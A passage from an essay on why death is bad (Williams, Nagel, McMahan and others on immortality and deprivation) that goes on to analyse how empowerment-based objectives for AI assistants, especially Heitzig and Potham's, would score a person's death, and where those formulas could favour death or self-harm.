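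Suppose instead that the figures of 10 and 2 leave out the value of choosing, and that each bit of choice adds $c$ units of welfare a year. Marta has 10 units and Leo has $2 + 3c$, so his death is the greater loss once $c$ exceeds about 2.7. At that point he gets four times as much welfare from being able to choose as from the pastime he chooses. Someone who values autonomy very highly might accept this, and on a deprivation account, choice can count as one of the goods that death takes away. On the option-loss account, however, choice has to be the only good, so Leo would lose more even if he disliked all eight pastimes and Marta loved her work.

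## A life that never has to end

On a deprivation account, death is bad at any age if enough good life would have followed. Bernard Williams argued that a person who went on living would eventually run out of good years. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. When the play takes place she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

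Williams thinks Elina is bored because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he generalizes from her to all of us: "Immortality, or a state without death, would be meaningless". He accepts that many people die too early, but thinks it is good that we die eventually.

### Keats at 24, Tolstoy at 82

Nagel thinks death can be bad at any age. Most people regard Keats's death at 24 as tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel agrees that Keats lost more, but says that it may still be terrible to die at 82, "or even at 806". Seen from outside, human beings have a natural lifespan of about a century, but a person's own experience contains no such limit, and her future seems open-ended to her. The fact that everyone dies doesn't make death any less bad, just as six months of agony before death would be no less unpleasant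 if everyone had to go through it.

Nagel's argument also relies on the claim that having experiences is good in itself, apart from what they contain, so life can be worth living even when its bad contents somewhat outweigh its good ones. If experience itself is worth 3 units a year, a year whose contents come to −1 is still worth 2. Nagel allows that enough evils could perhaps outweigh the value of experience, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean that this value outweighs any evils that come with it, and objects that many people would rather be unconscious during surgery than suffer through it. He concludes only that if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, a bad end may await us all.

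Elina's boredom matters more if experience has no value of its own. In *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, Mosakas (2025) argues that a life containing nothing good or bad is no better for a person than not existing. If Elina's future years would be empty in this way, each is worth 0 on Mosakas's view and 3 on Nagel's, so she loses something by dying only on Nagel's view.

The life comparative account also has a problem if the comparison life is endless. At 8 units a year, an endless life has an infinite total, so Keats and Tolstoy would both have lost an infinite amount. We can still say that Keats missed 58 years that Tolstoy had, worth 464 units, but we can't get that figure by subtracting one infinite loss from the other.

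### Desires that give a reason to live

Williams explains why death is bad in terms of what people want. Some desires are conditional on staying alive. A woman who wants to die may still want food and warm clothes for as long as she lives, but these desires give her no reason to live longer. *Categorical* desires do give people a reason to live longer. For example, a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life can help her if he stays alive.

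In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, a 1992 draft, McMahan develops this into an account on which death is bad for a person only because it prevents her from satisfying her categorical desires about her own life. Williams allowed for other explanations. McMahan's account also requires a comparison with the life she would have had if she had not died. If a novelist would never have finished her book, death does not deprive her of finishing it, though she may have been unfortunate in other ways.

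An Epicurean could reply that death removes desires without frustrating them, since a dead novelist no longer wants to finish anything. McMahan answers by considering a person who survives the loss of a desire. If a drug took away the novelist's ambition, she would avoid the frustration of failing, but this would be a poor substitute for finishing the book. He sees no reason why losing the desire should become harmless when she dies too.

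The desire account can conflict with both measures of Marta's and Leo's deaths. Suppose Marta badly wants to finish restoring the organ, while Leo drifts between his pastimes and wouldn't mind if they all ended. Marta's death thwarts a categorical desire but removes no options. Leo's death removes 3 bits and deprives him of 40 units of welfare, but thwarts no categorical desire. The conflict is even clearer with Elina, who after three centuries of practice may be able to do more than anyone else alive but has nothing she wants to live for. On the desire account, her death isn't bad for her, even if she would have made a friend the following year and been happy again.

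McMahan thinks the account leaves out too much. Some people agree to have a child only because their partner wants one, then find that being a parent matters to them more than anything they had planned. If such a man dies before his child is born, he loses something very good that he never wanted. A teenager who dies loses decades of things he did not yet care about. An infant's few desires are for immediate things such as being held, so the account implies that death could be bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep.

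A defender could count the desires that people would have formed later. McMahan replies that the loss of future goods explains the same things better. He still gives desire a smaller role. If two people lose equally good futures to which they have equally strong ties, he thinks the one who had wanted that future loses more.

### Staying the same or changing

Williams sets two conditions for an endless life to be desirable. It should clearly be *me* who lives it, and the later life should be suitably related to the aims that make me want to survive now. He thinks nobody can keep meeting both without becoming bored. If Elina's character stays fixed, she eventually exhausts everything that appeals to someone like her. If new categorical desires replace her old ones, she may stop being bored, but her life no longer serves the aims for which she took the elixir.

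In the second half of this dilemma, Williams worries that Elina now has no basis for judging whether a later life with a completely different character would be desirable. He doesn't claim that she would literally be another person, and elsewhere he defends a view on which survival depends on the body. But we often want to develop interests that we don't yet have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that gradual change is very different from annihilation. McMahan's reluctant father changes a great deal when his child is born, and it would be odd to say that his new life is of no value to the man he was the year before.

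John Martin Fischer challenges the first half. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he thinks Williams assumes that every pleasure eventually exhausts itself. Some pleasures do, and a man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may have no wish to climb it again. But Fischer thinks other pleasures can be repeated without end if they are suitably spaced out, and good meals and music seem to be of this kind. People can enjoy music for eighty years without tiring of it, but the claim that they could do so for eighty thousand years is a guess, and so is Williams's prediction that they couldn't.

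A supporter of Williams might object that wanting a good meal is a conditional desire and so cannot give anyone a reason to go on living. This objection raises a difficulty, because Williams uses categorical desires to explain both why people want to go on living and what makes up their characters. Ben Bradley and Kris McDaniel argue that no single kind of desire can do both, according to *Meaning & Death*, a set of podcast notes from Mortality Matters. Suppose that a love of music gives Elina a reason to live but isn't a deep part of who she is. Two centuries later she could replace it with a love of chess and remain much the same woman. The dilemma would then no longer apply to her, because the desires that give her a reason to live can change while her character does not.

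1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes two further ways out. Some categorical desires may be inexhaustible, such as a scientist's desire to find out how the universe works. Or a person might forget that she had satisfied a desire and enjoy satisfying it again. On McMahan's account, however, forgetting would weaken her reason to care about those later years, because memory is one of the ties that give her that reason. The more she forgets, the more she resembles the patient in the Cure.

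### How dull may the extra years be?

Mosakas considers similar arguments about lives that are very long but still finite. The subject has become less fanciful since Williams wrote, although the technology for extending human life that much is still under development. Mosakas reports that a single genetic change has lengthened the lives of mice by about half.

Mosakas's main opponent is Leon Kass, who doubts that twenty more years would add much happiness, just as he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games. Mosakas replies that extra years are worth having if they contain more good than bad, even if they are less fresh than earlier ones. Suppose the value of a year starts at 8 units and falls by 0.02 every year. It reaches zero at the age of 400, and from then on life is not worth extending. Someone who dies at eighty still loses 1,024 units. Williams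 could therefore be right about eternity even if everyone who has died of old age died much too soon.

Kass also argues that people take life seriously because they know it will end. Mosakas answers that people who lived longer could still die from disease, accident or violence, so a longer life would not make them complacent. This reply works for people who have merely stopped ageing, but it doesn't defend a life that could not end.

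Williams's argument may not depend on endlessness. IEET, an institute that publishes on the ethics of technology, reports Samuel Scheffler's criticism that Williams's examples are not really about immortality and, if they persuade us, have much wider significance. Elina is only 342, and if she had to become bored by then, the same would be true of anyone with a fixed character who lived that long, and probably of some people who live to ninety.

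Gorman defends a weaker conclusion than Williams's: some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is sound advice about a life that can never end, because losing the bet means being bored for eternity. If each further dose of the elixir is a choice, as it was for Elina, the risk is much smaller, because a person would face only some tedious years before they stopped taking it. Mosakas thinks that when we don't know how enjoyable a longer life would be, it is more sensible to extend it and find out than to accept death, which is irreversible. Nobody has lived long enough to provide evidence, and *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side of the debate over Williams's argument has firm grounds for its claims.

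### Ties across centuries

Even if Elina's years stayed good, on the time-relative interest account she might have little reason at 42 to care about her fourth century, because the prudential unity relations weaken with time. In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, Walter Glannon (2002) argues that much longer lives would be undesirable for this reason. In *A Response to Walter Glannon*, Harris (2002) interprets him as saying that psychological life would not lengthen as much as biological life, and that the original person might eventually no longer exist.

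*Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* reports evidence that people care less about a future self to whom they feel less connected. In its experiments, participants rated the psychological connection between two parts of their lives. The stronger they rated it, the less they discounted money and good days at work over that interval. These results don't establish whether people are right to weigh their futures this way.

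The discount makes a large difference over centuries. If the weight falls by 2 percent a year, starting from 1 for the coming year, then an endless life is worth

$$8 \times (1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots) = \frac{8}{0.02} = 400$$

units to Elina now, the same as fifty years at full weight. The infinite total has become a modest number, and everything after her first two centuries contributes only about 7 of the 400 units.

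That result depends on the weight falling towards zero. In McMahan's 1992 draft, the weight also depends on psychological continuity, which Elina could keep even if at 342 she remembered nothing of being 42. Suppose continuity keeps the weight from ever falling below 0.05. A thousand good years are then worth about 720 units to her instead of 400, and an endless life is again worth infinitely much. McMahan's account doesn't settle whether there is such a minimum or how high it is.

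Weak ties also support Glannon's conclusion less than they seem to. If a good century is worth very little to Elina now, she has reason not to give up much for it, but no reason to avoid it. Mosakas similarly replies that weakened connections might make death a smaller deprivation, but the later goods would still be good for the person who had them. Elina is also as closely tied to the following year at 342 as she was at 42, so with the same good years ahead, she loses 400 units by dying at either age.

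### A ceiling on options

Long lives score very differently under empowerment. A death that is sure to happen reduces the score to 0 if it falls within the horizon and doesn't affect the score if it falls beyond it, as with the officer and Boris's bullet. Whatever the horizon, the score doesn't fall gradually as death gets nearer.

There is also a limit to how high the score can go. The mutual information between actions and outcomes cannot exceed the entropy of the outcomes. If the world has $N$ distinguishable states, that entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely, so:

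$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) \leq \log_2 N$$

In a world of 1,024 states, no agent can have more than 10 bits. An agent on a small grid reaches its ceiling once it has enough steps to get to every square, and further steps add nothing.

The next example, this report's own calculation, compares three futures for a woman who can reach any of 1,024 states within a year, as long as she is alive. In the first she has ten good years, in the second she has ten good years followed by 990 empty ones, and in the third she has a thousand good years. A good year is worth 8 units and an empty one 0, her ties weaken by 2 percent a year, and she dies just after the last year ends.

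| Measure | 10 good years | 10 good, 990 empty | 1,000 good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, simple sum | 80 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Welfare, weighted by ties | 73 | 73 | 400 |
| Empowerment, one-year horizon | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Empowerment, twenty-year horizon | 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| One-year empowerment, summed over life | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

With a one-year horizon, a thousand-year life scores no higher than a ten-year one. The twenty-year horizon gives them different scores, but it scores the woman with ten good years left the same as someone already dead. Neither horizon nor the sum distinguishes the empty centuries from the good ones.

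A modeller could raise the ceiling by describing the world in more detail. If the woman keeps a diary and the model includes its contents in her state, two lives that end in the same room can count as different outcomes. The number of possible outcomes then grows as she lives longer, until the diary is full. After that she can record something new only by erasing something old, and the ceiling applies again, at a higher level.

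Real lives end at uncertain times, but a short horizon still leaves out most of what a longer life offers. Suppose a person who never ages has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, whatever she does, so she lives about a hundred years on average. By the earlier formula for unavoidable risks, her one-year empowerment is 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 bits. If medicine cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, she can expect to live about a thousand years, but her score rises only to 9.99 bits. With a hundred-year horizon, the same improvement raises her score from about 3.7 bits to 9.0.

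Adding up the yearly scores rewards survival more directly, but it rewards every year in which the person has any options. Discounting later years, as the maximum occupancy principle does, keeps the total finite. At a discount of 2 percent a year, the ten-year life totals about 91 bits and both long lives total 500, so the long lives still tie. If the 990 empty years were mildly unpleasant instead, at −1 unit each, the woman's welfare would total −910 units, but her undiscounted empowerment would still total 10,000 bits.

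## An AI assistant told to preserve people's power

The controllers that balance poles and bicycles protect their own options. An AI assistant could use the same kind of formula to keep as many options as possible open for a person. It would then have a reason to keep her alive, as long as the formula counts her death as a loss. Whether the formula does so depends on details that hardly matter while everyone in the model survives.

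### From the robot's options to the person's

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws with three quantities measured in bits. Asimov's laws say that a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority, but robots cannot easily apply a word like "harm". The first quantity, human empowerment, measures how far a person's actions determine what she later senses. The second, the robot's own empowerment, stands in for self-preservation. The third, "transfer empowerment", measures how far the person's actions affect what the robot senses, which gives the robot a reason to stay where she can direct it.

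In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. The robot has an incentive to block the beam only when she is close enough to get past it within the horizon. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever it comes too near a person, which reduces its own empowerment to zero. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from people.

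The nearest thing to a test involving death used a computer game. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues gave a player a companion that maximized a weighted mixture of the empowerment measures. When two enemies threatened them both, the companion first escaped death, then rescued the player and finally defended itself. The player had more health and could survive a hit, so Salge and Polani think this order may have been in the player's interest. They suggest that a robot that planned far enough ahead would protect itself anyway, because it couldn't help anyone later if it were destroyed.

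They also accept that the horizon is a serious limit. Their robot might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but it would need a far longer horizon to restrict someone's freedom now to protect her options in ten years. Their scenarios include only one person, so the robot never has to choose between people.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose a less direct approach, which is to build agents that can die and that maximize their own empowerment over long periods. Such an agent's future options often depend on others who share its surroundings, so it may learn to protect their options too. This gives the agent a reason to protect people who are useful to it, but little reason to protect a newborn or a paralysed woman who can do nothing for it. An objective that refers directly to people's power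 gives the agent a reason to protect them as well.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham have worked out the most detailed version of such an objective. In their 2025 paper, they tested an early version with a robot in a small grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way, because this let her reach more squares.

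The version in their 2026 paper builds up a person's power in three steps.

A goal is the set of all states of the world in which it is attained. "The organ is restored" includes every state with a restored organ, whatever else is true. The system works from a broad list of goals a person might have, rather than guessing which one she has. Every possible state must belong to at least one goal on the list.

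**The chance of attaining each goal.** For each goal $g$, the system estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if she were pursuing it:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is already attained in state } s\\ \gamma_h \times \text{the average of } C_g \text{ at the next step} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C_g$ is 0 if no steps remain and she hasn't reached the goal. With the discount factor $\gamma_h$ at 0.9, a goal she is certain to reach in three steps counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what she expects others to do.

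**Individual power.** The system raises each of these chances to a power $\zeta$ (zeta), adds them up and takes the logarithm:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Because $\zeta$ is greater than 1, reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2. Two outcomes that a person can bring about for certain then give $\log_2(2 \times 1^2) = 1$ bit, while four that she can bring about only half the time give $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

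This already improves on counting options. An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer people as many options as it could, but Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop adding options once more would lead to too many mistakes. If a person chooses according to a standard model of imperfect decisions with a reliability of 3, the best number of options is about 19.

### One person's score after her death

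The calculations about death that follow are this report's own, because none of the worked examples in the two papers is about an individual person's death. The examples include a permanent coma, a road collision that reduces people's power, and the destruction of the robot, which counts as a loss only because the person then has to manage without its help.

Suppose four later outcomes are possible, each is a separate goal, and the present state already attains a fifth goal. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, a woman who can choose any of the four outcomes has a power of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If she dies, other people choose among the outcomes. The system assumes those people might want anything, so each outcome has a 25 percent chance.

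| Her situation | Sum of squared chances | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, can choose any of the four | 1 + (4 × 1²) = 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Alive but powerless, others decide | 1 + (4 × 0.25²) = 1.25 | 0.32 bits |
| Dead, others decide | 1 + (4 × 0.25²) = 1.25 | 0.32 bits |
| Dead, one outcome certain | 1 + 1² = 2 | 1 bit |

A dead woman keeps 0.32 bits because the formula measures whether a goal would come about, and other people can bring it about without her. This recalls the desire theorist's claim that events after a person's death can be good or bad for her. But desire theorists consider what she actually wanted, which the formula leaves out. She would have 1 bit after her death whether her executors were certain to carry out her will or certain to do what she had spent her life opposing.

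As with empowerment, death and complete powerlessness get the same score when everything else is equal. Unlike empowerment, this measure can score a living state below death. Suppose the woman is alive but easily confused, and gets the outcome she aims for 40 percent of the time. Her sum is 1 + (4 × 0.4²) = 1.64, which gives 0.71 bits. If her death would make one of the four outcomes certain, it would raise her score to 1 bit. She would then score higher alive than dead only if she succeeded more than half the time.

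This does not depend on whether her life is good. The preference for reliability makes sense when it leads a robot to give someone clear instructions or a door that always opens. It goes wrong here because it also rewards certainty she does nothing to produce.

### Should the dead stay in the count?

To compare outcomes for several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their scores:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

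$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Each person adds a positive amount to the sum, and that amount shrinks as she gains power. Because of the minus sign, the total rises as the sum falls.

If two people have 1 bit each and $\xi$ is 1, each adds a half, so the sum is 1 and the total is 0. If one of them dies, the result depends on how the modeller treats her in the calculation.

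| | Sum | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| Both alive with 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| One dies and counts at 0 bits | 0.5 + 1 | −0.58 |
| One dies and drops out of the count | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both live and a third person is born with 1 bit | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 | −0.58 |

If the calculation leaves out the dead, the death improves the total by a whole bit. Any death would improve it, however powerful the person was, because leaving her out always takes a positive amount off the sum. Births lower the total. In this example, a new person with as much power as the others lowers it by the same amount as a death counted at 0 bits.

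Heitzig and Potham warn that in "very large contexts" their approach is likely to run into problems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. They also expect problems over who counts as human. The table shows that the problems in population ethics can arise with two people.

Their notation keeps the set of people fixed, which suggests that the dead stay in the count. Keeping them there prevents the system from improving the total by removing people. But if the set also includes everyone who might be born later, a person who is never born adds as much to the sum as one who has died, and the system has as much reason to create people as to keep them alive. The objective would then treat the time before birth and the time after death alike, as Lucretius did, but count both as losses.

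Dividing the sum by the number of living people would remove the reward for a smaller population. In the example, the death would then leave this average unchanged, since the survivor has 1 bit, as both people did before. But the average would still improve if a person with less power than the others died.

Counting the dead as having 0 bits seems the best of these choices, but it has the odd effect that the system protects people's lives less the less power they have. With $\xi$ at 1, a death adds $1 - 2^{-I}$ to the sum, which is 0.999 for someone with 10 bits, 0.875 for someone with 3 bits and 0.5 for someone with 1 bit. For the woman who is completely paralysed but content, it is 0. The formula strongly discourages taking power from people who have little, but it gives no reason to keep someone alive once they have none.

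### When death ends the model

The system also has to compare different moments. In the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure, each moment adds a cost of $2^{-P}$:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\, 2^{-P_t}$$

Take a single person who has 3 bits of power while she lives, and let the robot's discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. Each moment of her life adds a penalty of 1/8, and each moment after her death adds 1 for as long as the model keeps running. The total discounted penalty is 10 if she dies now and about 4.3 if she dies after ten more steps, so the robot has good reason to keep her alive.

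If her death ends the model, no penalties follow it. Dying now carries a penalty of 1, while ten more steps of life followed by death carry a total penalty of about 1.16, so the system would score her immediate death as the better outcome. In this model, more life improves the score only if the person's effective number of goals is greater than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

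The 2026 paper assumes, for simplicity, that every model eventually ends. This is harmless if all the futures being compared end at the same time and a dead person is counted at 0 bits until then. In the 2025 paper's coma example, time keeps running after the person loses consciousness. But a programmer who ended a simulation when the user died, as is common in machine learning, could reverse the system's preference without noticing.

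An appendix to the 2026 paper raises a similar difficulty. It describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over her lifetime, and suggests that her life expectancy could inform how much her future counts. The formula adds up terms that lower her score, so discounting her future more heavily makes her look more powerful. Someone with a steady 3 bits scores −0.32 with a discount factor of 0.9, but 2 with the heavier discounting of a 0.5 factor. A measure that favours the least powerful would therefore give less priority to a person with a short life expectancy.

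### A person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham's strongest protection for individuals is their Corollary 4.1. Suppose one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, and $k$ other people also start with 1 bit each. If $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$, nothing the system gives those $k$ people can make up for the loss.

The proof compares the sum before and after the change. Before, the $k + 1$ people together add $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person who lost her power adds 1, and the others add a positive amount however powerful they become, so the sum rises and the total falls. The 2025 paper describes this as not taking away a person's "last binary choice" and connects it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which no gain to others can override.

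With $\xi$ at 1, the value they chose in 2025, the guarantee covers only one other person. Raising two others from 1 bit to just over 2 bits each outweighs the loss. A value of 3 extends the guarantee to seven people, and a value of 10 extends it to 1,023.

The number of people matters a great deal when the loss is a death. Suppose that eight billion people have 10 bits each, and that the dead count at 0 bits. With $\xi$ at 1, giving everyone else another 0.0000002 bits would make up for one death. With $\xi$ at 4, no gain for everyone else could make up for one death, or even for a 1 percent risk of one. If $\xi$ is below about 3.3, a large enough gain for everyone else can always make up for the death.

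Both extremes are unattractive. The first would justify killing someone to give billions of people trivial gains, which is a familiar objection to adding up welfare. The second would forbid vaccinating the whole world if doing so gave one particular person a 1 percent risk of dying. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to those minimal rights. The right value of $\xi$ also depends on how many people the model includes and how much power they have, so designers cannot use the same value everywhere.

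### The pill that nobody is expected to take

The 2025 paper examines self-harm through a hypothetical case in which the robot decides whether to let a person have a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power because it gives her one more option. Taking it reduces her power to 0 bits because staying alive is then the only goal she can attain.

Suppose that she can attain the equivalent of $x$ goals without the pill, that the extra option adds $v$ (between 0 and 1), and that she would take the pill with probability $p$ at each step. When $x$ is large, the robot provides it only if

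$$p \lesssim \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{v}{x^2}$$

With 100 goals and a discount factor of 0.99, $p$ must be below about $v$ in a million. The 2026 paper likewise predicts, without a calculation, that the robot will supply the means of self-harm only if it expects that the person will most probably not use them. It will be even more reluctant to supply the means of harming others.

For an assistant that might be talking to someone in a crisis, this is a reassuring default. It withholds the means from the people most likely to use them. Heitzig and Potham's exact inequality also shows where the default fails. The following thresholds are this report's own calculation, with $v$ close to 1:

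| Goals she can attain without the pill | Highest chance of use, per step, at which the robot provides it |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in a million |
| 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 300 |
| 1 | any |

The fewer options someone has, the more readily the robot gives her the pill, because by this measure she has less to lose. The example assumes that $x$ is greater than 1. If she can attain only one goal, the robot provides the pill even if she is certain to take it. People who are isolated, ill or in prison may have very few options, and an assistant should be most careful with them.

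The result would be the same for a pill that killed her, if being dead also counts as attaining one goal. The robot would also treat a healthy person in a brief crisis the same as a dying patient in unbearable pain, if both had 100 goals within reach and were equally likely to take the pill, because suffering affects the calculation only if it changes what people can do.

### Not guessing what people want

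Heitzig and Potham defend leaving people's actual goals out of the measure partly on safety grounds, because a system that acts on its estimate of what someone wants can do great damage if the estimate is wrong. This is an advantage in questions of life and death, since an assistant that never estimates how good a person's life is cannot wrongly conclude that it is not worth living. The assistant can still favour a person's death for other reasons, as the confused woman's case shows.

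They also suggest a middle way, in which the system starts without knowing a person's goals and gradually learns which are more likely. Her power would then depend most on the goals she probably has. This would help with the executors, because an outcome she had spent her life opposing would no longer score as well as the one she wanted. But if the system concluded that a patient's overriding goal was to die, her death would count as achieving it, and the prediction about the pill could reverse. The system would again rely on a judgement about her wishes that might be mistaken.

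### A coin toss between life and death

Their other defence is soft maximization, which limits the harm from errors in the measure but sometimes makes the system take a bad action by chance. The 2025 paper describes a robot that opens boxes of switches for a person, where some of the switches would destroy the world. Because the robot might press one of those switches, it eventually scores better by leaving the next box closed.

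How often a soft maximizer takes a fatal action depends on how many people its model includes. Suppose two actions differ only in whether one person dies, and everyone's power stays constant afterward. Suppose also that $\xi$ is 1 and that $\beta$, which controls how strongly the system maximizes, is 5, the value in the grid experiment. By this report's own calculation, the system is about 35 trillion times as likely to choose the safe action if its model includes two people with 10 bits of power each. If the model includes eight billion such people, the system chooses the safe action about 50.00002 percent of the time.

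One death hardly changes a total over eight billion people, and a soft maximizer chooses actions with nearly equal scores with nearly equal probability. A stronger aversion to inequality would solve this problem. With $\xi$ at 4, the system would be about 50 billion times as likely to choose the safe action, but it would also reject a 1 percent risk to one person, however large the benefit to everyone else.

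A designer could instead limit the model to the people nearby, so that each life makes a large difference to the total, but then other people can lose power without affecting the score. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier assistants, most of which considered only one user. It shows that an assistant that helps its user can take influence away from a bystander, so that actions that would have led to different futures all lead to the same one. Heitzig and Potham's total covers bystanders, but only those the designer has included in the model. If the designer leaves someone out, her death changes the score only through its effects on the people who are included.
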